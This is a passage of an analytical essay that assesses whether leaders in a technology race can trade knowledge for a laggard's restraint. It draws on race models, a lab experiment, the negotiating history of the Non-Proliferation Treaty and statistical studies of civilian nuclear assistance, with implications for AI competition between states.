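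Camacho and colleagues compare their theory with patents that inventors from one country took out in another between 1995 and 2018, using sanctions between two countries as a sign of conflict. Among pairs under sanctions, a 10 per cent larger technological distance is associated with about 1 per cent fewer patents flowing from leader to laggard. This fits their prediction that leaders hold back from distant rivals and, broadly, the upper limit on the gap in Stafford and Trager's example. The support for either model is weak, however, because firms take out foreign patents largely to protect markets, the data do not separate dual-use from civilian technology, and none of these transfers was made in exchange for a promise to stay out of a race.

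## Other race models and a laboratory experiment

In Stafford and Trager's game, the leader controls what the laggard learns, and the bargain works only if both states know how far apart they are. Other models of technology races change these assumptions. None includes a trade of knowledge for restraint, so they cannot test the bargain itself, but they show which of its assumptions matter most.

### What rivals know about each other

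Sharing knowledge also reveals capabilities. A laggard that receives the leader's research learns roughly how advanced the leader is, and the leader has to find out what the laggard already knows. In *Racing to the precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that this kind of information can make a race between hostile rivals more dangerous. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager built a more general model that includes the 2016 model as a special case.

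Two states compete to develop a risky military technology. Each has a fixed research capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Each unit of safety lowers the state's performance in the race by one unit. The winner deploys the technology, which works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for both. The outcome is worth 1 to a state if it deploys the technology successfully, 1 − η if its rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where η measures enmity.

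Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assume that the state with the higher performance always wins. If both states' capabilities are public, the gap between them is 0.3 and enmity is 0.9, the laggard will keep cutting safety until winning is worth no more to it than losing. To stay ahead, the leader has to cut its own safety to 0.3/0.9, or about 0.33, which leaves a two-in-three chance of disaster. With a gap of 0.9 or more, the leader could be completely safe and still win.

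If each state knows only its own capability, it cannot react to a rival just behind it. A strong state thinks it is probably ahead and invests in safety, so the danger comes mainly from races between two weak states. With enmity at 0.9 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 3, the formulas for this special case give a 27 per cent chance of disaster when capabilities are public and 13 per cent when they are private. But if capabilities range only from 0 to 1, private capabilities are slightly more dangerous, with a 65 per cent chance of disaster compared with 63 per cent when they are public.

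Whether making capabilities public lowers the risk of disaster also depends on how much luck matters in research. Emery-Xu and colleagues replace the leader's certain win with a probability that rises with its lead in performance, at a rate they call decisiveness. A state that leads by 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time at a decisiveness of 6, and 88 per cent at 20. In their main simulation, making capabilities public lowers the risk when decisiveness is below 6 and raises it when decisiveness is above 6.

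Revealing capabilities has two opposite effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, and states that discover they are close cut safety in order to win. When decisiveness is low, meaning that luck matters a great deal, cutting safety gains little even against a close rival, so the first effect is larger. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development and high near the end, so the openness that a sharing agreement requires would be fairly safe at first and become more dangerous as the technology neared completion. If the agreement collapsed late, the two states would start racing with a good idea of how close they were.

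The model also gives one argument for having the laggard stop its research. If the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, each state benefits less from its own caution and so invests less in safety.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the NPT as an example of a safe race, in which most states know that they are far behind and do not compete. They chose the case to illustrate their model, and it cannot separate the effect of states knowing they are behind from the effects of civilian nuclear assistance, inspections and the threat of retaliation.

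### Whether catching up makes a race safer

*Safety Not Guaranteed* found that helping a laggard catch up can lead to a second risky deployment, but this danger applies when rivalry is only moderate. Between bitter enemies, such help may have the opposite effect. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a 2021 paper by Stafford and co-authors, apparently an earlier version of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which found that a larger gap between rivals raises risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. Presumably a state that cannot bear to lose and has little chance of winning safely has more reason to gamble. Helping it catch up could then reduce the danger to both states, though bitter enemies are also the least likely to agree to share anything.

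In the special case with public capabilities, by contrast, a wider gap never makes the race more dangerous. This seems to be because only the winner deploys, so a state that is far behind can do no damage, as it could in desperation if each state decided for itself when to deploy. Stafford and Trager's sharing bargain keeps the gap constant, so it also rules out any safety that might come from the laggard catching up.

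### Slowing down together

Fudenberg and Koh examine when two competing firms would both hold back without exchanging knowledge. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research, advances at a fixed speed g, less than 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is beyond the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at a lower rate β as its rival's capability rises. Firms discount future profits at rate r.

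The outcome depends on the effective hazard, λ_eff, which is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as valuable as it is under the actual, changing rate. If λ_eff is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not. Between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing (advancing no faster than safety does) are equilibria. Above (1 − g)α, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing all the time is not.

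In the middle range, a firm cannot prevent a race by slowing down on its own, because a rival that expects one will catch up. For both to hold back, each has to believe that the other will also stop at the threshold.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys, after a delay L. A firm can cheat for that long and build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds by racing. Racing is an equilibrium for any delay. Their proposition gives the conditions for joint pacing:

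- If λ_eff < (1 − g)(α − β), no delay is short enough.
- If λ_eff ≥ (1 − g)(α − β) and the hazard always stays below (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium if and only if L ≤ L\*.
- If λ_eff ≥ (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium at any delay.

The maximum delay L\* is the point at which cheating becomes as valuable as pacing, B(L\*) = P. Here P = 1/[r − g(α − β)], and B(L) is the value of racing against a rival that keeps pacing for a time L and races after that:

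B(L) = ∫₀ᴸ e^(−(r − α + βg)s − Λ(s)) ds + e^(β(1 − g)L) ∫_L^∞ e^(−(r − α + β)s − Λ(s)) ds

Λ(s) is the hazard that has built up by time s. The first integral covers the period before the rival notices. The factor multiplying the second integral is the lasting benefit of the head start.

The maximum delay is very sensitive to the danger. The table shows solutions to the condition for a constant hazard, using values from one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations (α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 1/2) and treating one unit of time as ten years. The ten-year unit is arbitrary, so only the pattern is meaningful.

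| Yearly hazard beyond the safety threshold | Longest delay at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| 5% or less | None |
| 6% | 0.9 years |
| 7.5% | 2.7 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
| 10% or more | Any |

Shared danger therefore supports restraint here, as it does for a distant leader in Stafford and Trager's game. But under this arrangement, a firm that is behind races until it draws level, and the leader may slow down or pause to let it catch up. The sharing bargain instead offers the laggard knowledge in return for staying behind.

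Faster safety progress (a higher g) makes pacing easier to sustain because it lowers both cutoffs. Firms cannot influence g in the model, but if sharing safety research did raise it, that would be a reason to share even without getting restraint in return.

### Knowledge that spreads anyway

In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader can punish a cheating laggard by no longer sharing knowledge. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a leader whose knowledge spreads without its consent. The follower advances through its own research, at speed a, and through diffusion, which closes a fixed share δ of the gap G each month. If the leader halts, a follower with constant research speed catches up after ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months. This is longer than the follower's original lag, because diffusion slows as the gap closes.

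In Gan's baseline, the follower is six months behind, needs twelve months to catch a halted leader and gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from diffusion. The first two figures are targets from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the third follows from them within the model, so none of them is a measurement. If the true share were close to 81 per cent, the sharing bargain would be weak, because the follower would already be getting most of what the leader could offer without having to promise anything. It would also lose little if the leader stopped sharing. A leader might have to secure its research before it had much to trade.

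Gan considers an agreement in which both countries pause capability research, continue safety research and pay for monitoring. Let C be the value of cooperating, R the value of an open race and T the value of cheating without being stopped in time. Monitoring must be intense enough to deter cheating and cost no more than either country gains from cooperating, C − R. If m is the expected number of findings per month against a country that cheats, and w is the number of months within which a finding is still useful, deterrence requires m ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)]/w.

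With illustrative values of 2.5 for C, 1 for R and 3.2 for T, the logarithm is 0.383. Monitoring costs 27 per unit of m, so neither country will pay for more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The agreement therefore needs a window of at least 0.383/0.056, which is about 6.9 months.

The window shrinks during the pause even though the capability gap does not, because computing power keeps growing and a follower that cheats later catches up faster. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years, and it drops below the required 6.9 months at month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement workable until month 31.8.

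Requiring the follower to match the leader's safety research extends the original date to month 25.5. In Gan's simulation of a three-year pause, this requirement cuts the risk of catastrophe by about a third. It applies only while both countries comply, so it makes cooperation more valuable without making cheating safer. A knowledge-sharing agreement could provide the same benefit by giving the follower safety methods that do little to advance its capabilities.

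A close laggard can prevent agreement in this model too. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but were still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would be possible at the baseline cost. This resembles the lower limit of Stafford and Trager's Goldilocks range. The upper limit has no direct counterpart here, because the leader gives no knowledge away. A stronger leader can still make agreement harder, because the follower has less to gain from cooperation. If the leader expected to get 60 per cent of the control at stake in a race, instead of half, the agreement would be workable only until month 2.9.

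Gan acknowledges that the national values in the example are not based on evidence, so the dates are not forecasts. The model also treats overtaking a paused leader as decisive, but in the same calibration, a leader that restarted on schedule would still reach the final milestone first. If only reaching that milestone first mattered, the follower would have much less reason to cheat.

The leader's threat to resume racing is another weak point. The example assumes a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe in an open race. The scenario behind the calibration implies 80 per cent, and at that level the leader would at first rather keep waiting than resume the race, even after catching the follower cheating. The threat becomes credible only after six months of safety research, and the agreement is workable only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Any bargain that relies on a threat to race has this problem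 if racing is dangerous enough.

### A race between paid participants

All these models assume that competitors calculate correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how real people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and 340 completed the experiment.

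Each participant played a company competing with one other company. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one, for an expected length of nine rounds. The player with more steps won 100 units, worth £2, and a tie split the prize. Payments in each round were only 0.6 to 2.4 units, so the prize mattered far more.

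A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Players who lost the race faced no setback.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and neither held. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They also expected a person's attitude to risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe choices.

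| Maximum risk | Participants analysed | Average share of Unsafe choices from round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

The difference between the 60 and 90 per cent groups was about 0.03 standard deviations, in the wrong direction. The 10 per cent group differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation, which was only just statistically significant. But the experimenters added that group after seeing the earlier results, and 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group. The difference is no longer significant once the analysis controls for nationality and other characteristics.

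The finding in the paper's title comes from exploratory analysis that the experimenters did after their predictions failed. In that analysis, the clearest pattern was that people copied their opponents. The odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times as high after the opponent had chosen it, depending on the statistical model.

The evidence on falling behind is much weaker. In the fullest model, if both players had just chosen Safe, each additional step of lead was associated with about 25% lower odds of choosing Unsafe (p = 0.048). Without the control for a player's first choice, the result is not significant (p = 0.113). In simpler models that average over all situations, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The fullest model also shows this reversal among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves. Fernández Domingos and Han caution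 that these associations do not establish cause and effect.

The rules may explain some of the copying. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and one player chooses Unsafe once against a rival who never does. That player wins by half a step and can expect about 99 units, even at a maximum risk of 90 per cent, compared with 59 if both always choose Safe. The rival can draw level by also choosing Unsafe once. Copying the choice would look like fear of falling behind, but the rival could equally be calculating its expected winnings. A player who is well behind also risks nothing by choosing Unsafe unless it catches up.

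### What this implies for a laggard asked to stay behind

The experiment gives a tentative reason to worry about the sharing bargain. If people tend to match a rival's moves, a laggard may find it hard to hold back while the leader continues its research. An agreement that both slow down, as in the models of Fudenberg and Koh and Gan, would require the two sides to behave more alike and might be easier to keep.

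But participants who stayed behind in the experiment received almost nothing for it. The leader could not offer them knowledge or money, and participants could not make agreements. Stafford and Trager would also expect a close laggard to race under those conditions. The experiment therefore provides evidence about what happens without a bargain, but little about whether a laggard would accept one.

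The experiment also differs greatly from a government's decision. Participants were anonymous individuals playing for a few pounds in a session of about twenty minutes. Both players started level, so anyone who was behind had only just fallen behind, and a setback hurt only the winner. Governments decide over years, through ministries, armed forces and legislatures, with intelligence about their rivals and other people's lives at stake. These differences could make a state more patient than a participant or more afraid of losing, and the experiment cannot show which.

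A more relevant experiment would start one player several steps behind and let the leader hand over steps in return for Safe choices. Varying the starting gap would show whether people make such deals mainly when the gap is intermediate, as Stafford and Trager's worked example predicts.

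## Was the Non-Proliferation Treaty a trade? The negotiating record

Neither the models nor the experiment can show that governments make this kind of deal, but Stafford and Trager argue that the NPT was one and present it as a case study of their model. They say that states without nuclear weapons gave up the chance of acquiring them partly in return for civilian technology, and that fewer states have the bomb as a result.

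Accounts of the treaty usually start with a forecast by President John F. Kennedy. In March 1963 he told reporters that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970, up from four at the time, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. Today there are nine: the five that the treaty recognises, plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea.

Kennedy's forecast is a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaty, because he was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and describing what might follow if the talks failed. *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents, reports that American intelligence warned in the mid-1960s that as many as 15 countries had incentives to build nuclear weapons. But a country with an incentive to build them may still decide not to, and the collection accepts that the treaty's effect on the numbers "can be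 debated".

### How peaceful uses got into the treaty

Ireland began calling for an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, but the superpowers took longer to want one. Miller (2015) argues that China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, and the fear that other countries would follow led the United States from opposing proliferation selectively to seeking a treaty for all countries.

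In 1965 the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a draft treaty dealing with the transfer of nuclear weapons. The hardest question was how the drafts would affect NATO. Moscow wanted to keep West Germany away from nuclear weapons, while Washington planned to share control of some with its European allies. Davenport notes that Washington eventually put agreement with Moscow ahead of those plans. The United States continued to station nuclear weapons in allied countries, and Alberque (2017) argues from the historical record that the treaty allows this. By the end of 1966 the two governments had agreed to prohibit transfers.

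States without nuclear weapons had already asked for more. In November 1965 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution calling for "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. Its sponsors were the eight non-aligned members of the disarmament conference in Geneva: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt).

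In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the treaty. The drafts confirmed a right to peaceful nuclear energy but did not require any state to help another. Mexico proposed amendments the following month. One required states to help others with peaceful nuclear energy if they could, especially in countries without nuclear weapons. Another required the nuclear-weapon states to negotiate in good faith on a list of disarmament measures, including a complete ban on nuclear tests. India and Sweden had also been pressing for disarmament commitments.

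The superpowers included versions of both amendments in their January 1968 draft but left out the list. Gibbons (2021), in *The Outlook for the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, calls the disarmament article a "watered down" response to what these states had wanted. In the General Assembly debate that spring, non-nuclear states got the peaceful-uses article widened to cover equipment and materials as well as information. The Assembly approved the treaty in June.

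This sequence gives Stafford and Trager considerable support. The superpowers didn't offer technology at the start, and they added a duty to share it after other states objected that the treaty was discriminatory. But the objectors wanted different things. West Germany, Italy and Japan already had nuclear industries and worried that inspections would hamper them or expose commercial secrets. Davenport reports that some European states asked to inspect themselves, which the United States opposed. Stafford and Trager count the requirement that safeguards avoid hampering economic development as part of the bargain, but for an industrial country this mainly protected the nuclear industry it already had.

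Many states also stood to gain from each other's promises. In 1962 the United Nations inquired into why countries without nuclear weapons might accept such a treaty, and Gibbons reports that the inquiry identified reciprocity as a driving force. A government that feared a neighbour's bomb had a reason to join even if nobody sold it a reactor. NuclearPolicy101's *International Nuclear Controls* (2021), a set of lecture notes, adds that the negotiators were concerned about accidental wars and "catalytic" ones, in which a small nuclear power draws in the large ones. Everyone would benefit from avoiding such wars, so the treaty would be worth having even if states received nothing else in return.

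### Whether Washington treated it as an exchange

The political scientist Dane Swango argued in a 2014 article on the role of nuclear assistance in the treaty's design that the treaty was not a trade. He reasoned that if it had been one, the negotiators would have had "a common, shared understanding" that they were exchanging nuclear help for promises not to build weapons. He concluded from diplomatic documents that they had no such understanding, and that the United States was unwilling to use its nuclear fuel supplies to make states join. It was willing to share technology with some states that did not join.

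Stafford and Trager reply that the promise of civilian help was essential to winning support for the treaty, whatever Washington intended. They quote Swango's own remark that non-aligned states and allies of the superpowers said they could not join a discriminatory system "unless they received something in exchange". This is a fair point about getting the treaty adopted, but it doesn't settle how much the promise of civilian help counted, since the same states also asked for disarmament and security guarantees.

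The model also requires that the leader share with the laggard only while the laggard stays out of the race, so a promise alone is not enough. If a country could buy American fuel and reactors without signing the treaty, wanting them gave it no reason to sign.

For the treaty's first few years, the evidence on this point favours Swango. Much of it comes from declassified documents that O'Mahoney (2020) used in *The smiling Buddha effect*, although he disagrees with Swango about the period that followed. In early 1969 President Richard Nixon told his National Security Council that there was to be "no arm twisting" of other states over the treaty. He went further in January 1972, when Japan had signed but not ratified. He told its prime minister, Eisaku Sato, that Japan might "take its time" and so keep any potential enemy (evidently China) concerned, then asked him to forget the remark. Nixon's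 adviser Henry Kissinger told Sato in 1973 that this was still American policy.

Suppliers also provided nuclear technology to countries outside the treaty. An Italian official observed in May 1974 that the United States was still sending nuclear material to such countries. A few weeks later, it announced plans to supply reactors and fuel to Egypt and Israel, neither of which was a party.

### Suppliers start to set conditions

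India's nuclear test of May 1974, which used plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied, changed this. In *Supply to Deny*, Gibbons (2019) argues that most major suppliers then made their help conditional on joining non-proliferation agreements, and that the offer of technology persuaded states to join. Her evidence comes from case studies of how governments decided whether to join. She names Indonesia, Japan and Egypt among the states that joined the NPT partly to get Western nuclear technology.

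O'Mahoney's three cases show in detail how the pressure worked.

**Italy** had signed the treaty in 1969. After the Indian test, some senior officials in its foreign ministry tried to delay ratification, and one published collection of essays included a call for an Italian bomb. In January 1975 Fred Iklé, who ran the US arms control agency, warned an Italian diplomat that Congress might act against nuclear cooperation and credits if Italy did not ratify. In March the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, visited Rome, and the Canadians promised to consider an Italian request for uranium, but only after ratification. Italy asked for a waiver that would have kept its safeguards agreement in force without the treaty, so that fuel could keep arriving. Its partners refused, and Italy ratified in May. Prime Minister Aldo Moro explained privately that the suppliers had "unmistakably conditioned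 their deliveries" on ratification.

**Japan** signed in 1970. Opponents of ratification pointed to the American offers to Egypt and Israel as proof that Japan could get nuclear fuel without the treaty. They also cited reports of what Nixon had told Sato. Washington then tightened the conditions on both deals and assured Tokyo that it wanted Japan to ratify. Kissinger said ratification would make nuclear exports simpler. Officials told a Japanese parliamentary committee that staying out would damage the country's nuclear power industry. Japan ratified in June 1976.

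**South Korea** was secretly trying to build nuclear weapons, and by late 1973 it had a $2 billion plan to acquire the capability within a decade. In December 1974 the Canadian cabinet decided to sell it a reactor only if it ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Canada's foreign minister told Seoul so in January 1975. South Korea ratified the treaty that April.

Japan is the most persuasive of these cases because its debate over ratification shifted when suppliers changed their terms. While countries outside the treaty could get reactors on easy terms, opponents used that as an argument against ratifying. Once the terms tightened, supporters could argue that Japan's energy supply depended on joining. Civilian nuclear supply was therefore a real inducement to join after 1974, even if Swango is right about 1968.

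This inducement differed from the one in the model, however. Canada and the United States were threatening to withhold uranium, enriched fuel, reactors and loans. Italy and Japan couldn't produce enough fuel themselves, so they needed regular deliveries, which gave the suppliers lasting influence. A supplier that taught them to make their own fuel would have lost some of that influence.

### Joining the treaty is not the same as giving up the bomb

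Gibbons's evidence is about decisions to join the treaty. Her argument that joining limits proliferation also depends on members facing more serious consequences if they later try to build a weapon. This is plausible, because a member has accepted inspectors and would have to break or leave a treaty to build a bomb. Iklé made a related argument to Kissinger in 1974, saying that ratification makes the decision to build one harder to take at home.

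The offer of a Canadian reactor persuaded South Korea to join the treaty, but was not enough by itself to end its weapons programme, which continued for about twenty months after ratification. O'Mahoney, citing earlier research, attributes the programme's end in December 1976 to American threats and a lack of technical progress.

Civilian inducements seem to have had the least effect on the governments that most wanted a bomb. GAO (1980), a report by the US Congress's audit office, counted 114 parties to the treaty in July 1980, when Washington was offering states incentives to join. Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa and Spain were among the countries that had neither signed nor ratified it. Four of those seven have built nuclear weapons at some point.

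Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect here, arguing that the nuclear powers made concessions because several countries were close to a weapon, while most of the others accepted because they were not too close. The holdouts fit that pattern, but they also fit a much simpler explanation, that civilian help appealed mainly to countries with little use for a bomb. West Germany and Japan were among the most technically capable countries in the world and both joined, so explaining their decisions requires looking at what else they were getting.

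### Guarantees, threats and collusion

West Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea were all under American military protection, and an ally that trusts such protection has less need of its own bomb. Stafford and Trager acknowledge this, and Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, credits security guarantees with easing the fears of states that went without nuclear weapons. In South Korea, President Park Chung Hee began moving towards a weapon in 1970, as the United States was withdrawing from Vietnam and from Southeast Asia more broadly. Doubts about American protection explain that timing better than anything to do with civilian technology.

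The historian Hal Brands, however, wonders in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017) how much of the guarantees' effect in West Germany and South Korea came from the guarantees themselves and how much from the American troops stationed there.

Other explanations put more weight on pressure. Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* treats proliferation as the result of many local rivalries. In each rivalry, both states would be better off if neither armed, but neither can trust the other to hold back. In this account, the superpowers respond with threats and bribes. The treaty's general terms are enough for some states, while others need extra compensation or a specific threat.

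*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) explains why two enemies would cooperate on non-proliferation. Coercing a would-be nuclear state is a burden that each superpower would rather leave to the other. Each also worries that if it restrains its own friends, the other will take advantage. The superpowers therefore have to collude, much as firms in a cartel do. Because they can't coerce every state, the arrangement works only if most states comply voluntarily under a "grand bargain", leaving only a few to coerce.

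The two parts support each other, because a state is more willing to go without the bomb if it expects the great powers to stop its neighbours from getting one. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of collusion in the negotiation and enforcement of the treaty, and test their theory against data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. They infer that the regime has substantially reduced proliferation. Their account fits well with an episode from the late 1970s, when Soviet officials detected preparations for a nuclear test in South Africa and told the Americans, who pressed the South African government to call it off.

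Historians have raised objections to the collusion theory. Coe and Vaynman trace the collusion to trouble inside the two alliances, especially with France and China. Leopoldo Nuti, in Maddux and Macdonald's forum, puts more weight on Soviet fears about West Germany and on the nuclear balance between the superpowers, which pushed both to stabilise Europe. O'Mahoney's documents are also hard to reconcile with the theory. Nixon was privately encouraging Japan to delay ratification in January 1972, nearly two years after the treaty took effect, and the most forceful pressure on Italy and South Korea came from Canada, which is not a superpower and has no nuclear weapons of its own.

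Even so, I find an explanation that combines bargain and coercion more convincing than one based on the bargain alone, if only because it accounts for both the many states that joined early and the few that joined only after being threatened.

 

In Stafford and Trager's game, the leader and the laggard are rival powers, and nobody above them can enforce a deal. Coe and Vaynman instead describe two rival powers that were both leaders and jointly policed everyone else. If Coe and Vaynman are right, the NPT is mainly evidence of what two leaders can get weaker states to accept, which is a different problem from a bargain between the United States and China over AI.

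### Egypt and Ukraine

Stafford and Trager name two countries that civilian nuclear assistance helped to persuade, Egypt and Ukraine, but give no evidence for either.

Egypt signed the treaty the day it opened for signature, 1 July 1968, but did not ratify it until February 1981. For years it had refused to ratify while Israel stayed out. It dropped that condition when it wanted Western reactors, and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States within months of ratifying. This supports Gibbons's claim that technology helped bring Egypt into the treaty. It is weaker evidence that technology stopped Egypt from building a bomb, because Egypt had largely lost interest in one by then and had made peace with Israel in 1979.

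Egypt also shows that suppliers can lose their influence when a buyer can go elsewhere. Gibbons noted in 2021 that Egypt had arranged Russian and Chinese help for its planned power station at El Dabaa while refusing an Additional Protocol. The United States and its allies largely require one from their customers, but she found little evidence that Russia and China did the same.

Ukraine inherited Soviet nuclear weapons in 1991, when it already had more than a dozen power reactors. Russia kept control of the codes needed to launch the missiles. In January 1994, Russia agreed to send Ukraine fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium within ten months, and Ukraine agreed to send Russia at least 200 warheads in the same period. Ukraine also got American money and debt relief. It joined the NPT that December, when Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States gave it security assurances.

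Civilian nuclear supply was therefore part of the deal, but as compensation for the uranium in the warheads. Ukraine received fuel for reactors it already knew how to run, which was closer to a payment than to the transfer of knowledge in the IAEA model. The fuel also came with other payments and assurances, so its separate effect is impossible to isolate.

### What archives can establish about motives

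Documents can establish who knew what, and when. Many scholars had credited the US Congress with South Korea's ratification, because a senator introduced a resolution on 7 March 1975 to hold up a reactor loan and Seoul ratified the following month. But O'Mahoney found that a Canadian diplomat had learned of Park's decision on 26 February, nine days before the resolution. Documents can also overturn the public version of events. A 1977 study of Japan's ratification described the American attitude as consistently favourable, but Nixon's conversation with Sato shows that it was not.

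Italy's and Japan's motives are harder to establish than the dates of their decisions. Moro said that the suppliers had left Italy little choice, which may have been his real reason or the easiest one to defend. Much of O'Mahoney's evidence about Italian and Japanese thinking comes from telegrams by American officials, who were trying to get both countries to ratify and may have been inclined to think their efforts were working.

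Elisabeth Roehrlich's history of the IAEA uses records the agency opened after 2016. According to Davenport's review, these records show that the governments negotiating NPT safeguards in the early 1970s expected the risk of public exposure, referral to the Security Council and loss of technical cooperation to help deter cheating. So some officials thought of civilian help as something a state could lose by cheating, even while Washington was offering reactors to non-members. *Into the bargain*, a dissertation on the negotiations from 1958 to 1970, disputes explanations that rest on superpower dominance, détente or the danger of the weapons themselves.

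Archives cannot show what a government would have done without an offer of civilian technology. The documents are most informative about countries such as Italy, Japan and South Korea, where officials argued over the treaty and suppliers applied pressure. Most states that joined never considered a bomb seriously enough to leave a record of why they decided against it.

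## Does civilian nuclear help spread weapons? The statistical studies

Statistical studies can include the many states that left no record of why they did not acquire nuclear weapons. For each country in each year, researchers record what civilian nuclear help it had and whether it began a weapons programme, then look for patterns. If the bargain worked, civilian help should not have made weapons much more likely, and joining the treaty should have kept some states from trying to build them.

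Studies of civilian nuclear help seem to contradict each other. Some find that it makes weapons more likely, even when it consists only of training. Others find that countries with nuclear power stations are no more likely than other countries to seek a bomb. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different kinds of help. The disagreement is hard to settle because so few countries have ever tried to build a weapon.

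Researchers usually treat starting a weapons programme and obtaining a weapon as separate outcomes. The political scientist Christopher Way counts a state as pursuing nuclear weapons once it has taken important steps towards them, such as a cabinet-level decision or work on technology with no other use. He counts a state that has only seriously considered the idea as exploring them. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) uses Way's list of programmes. On that list, 17 countries have pursued nuclear weapons at some time since 1954, when the first power reactor began supplying a grid, and seven of them succeeded.

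### Agreements, sensitive technology and IAEA projects

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, made the broadest case that civilian help spreads weapons. He assembled more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, covering technology, materials or know-how for peaceful purposes. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to acquire a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. This held even for help that suppliers often regard as harmless, such as training scientists or providing a research reactor. Fuhrmann concluded that no civilian assistance is "proliferation-proof".

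In his 2008 dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, Fuhrmann argues that civilian nuclear help changes both what a state wants and what it can do. It creates a nuclear bureaucracy and a body of trained people, which make a government more willing to start a weapons programme. It also supplies equipment that has both civilian and military uses. For example, the machine that hospitals use to break up kidney stones needs a high-precision electronic switch that can also detonate a nuclear weapon. In 1998 Iraq, which was allowed medical imports under a UN embargo, ordered several of these machines and 120 extra switches as spare parts. Germany approved the machines, but the spare switches never arrived.

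The dissertation uses Cox regression to test the argument about starting a weapons programme. This method compares countries that start a programme at a given time with those that could have but did not, and estimates how much the help each had received raises or lowers the chance of starting one. Fuhrmann repeated the analysis with other researchers' start dates for the programmes, because the results can depend on those dates.

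In his 2012 book *Atomic Assistance*, Fuhrmann adds that the link is strongest for countries that go through an international crisis after receiving help. A government may accept help without intending to build a bomb, then face a threat when it already has the engineers to build one. If this is common, a state can sincerely promise to use the help peacefully and still break that promise years later. The pattern is also a little harder to explain by saying that governments sought help because they already wanted weapons, though a government that expected a crisis might have sought help in advance.

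Countries that sign nuclear agreements do not always receive help. Miller points out that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data, including Denmark, Peru and Uruguay, signed agreements related to nuclear power but had not begun building a power reactor by 2003. A count of agreements gives theirs the same weight as agreements that produced a working plant. The count may partly measure how interested a government was in nuclear technology, or how many countries it was on good terms with.

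Matthew Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2010) examines a much narrower kind of help, which he calls sensitive nuclear assistance. It covers transfers of bomb designs and of enrichment or reprocessing technology. Kroenig found that states receiving this help are more likely to get nuclear weapons. France, for instance, helped Israel build a reactor and a reprocessing plant from the late 1950s, and China supplied Pakistan with sensitive technology and enough highly enriched uranium for a few bombs.

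This association is plausible because such help removes the hardest step in making a weapon. But some of the help was never civilian, and a government that asks for a bomb design already wants a bomb. Kroenig's result supports withholding enrichment and reprocessing technology more strongly than it supports withholding other civilian nuclear technology.

In *Correspondence* (2010), Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues responded to Fuhrmann's article in *International Security*, the journal that had published it, and Fuhrmann replied there. The difference between Fuhrmann's findings and Kroenig's matters a great deal for any sharing agreement. If only sensitive assistance is dangerous, suppliers can share most civilian technology and withhold a short list of items, but that won't be enough if training and research reactors are dangerous too. The effects of the two kinds of help are hard to separate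 statistically because some countries received both. Pakistan and Iran, for example, received sensitive technology from China as well as ordinary civilian help.

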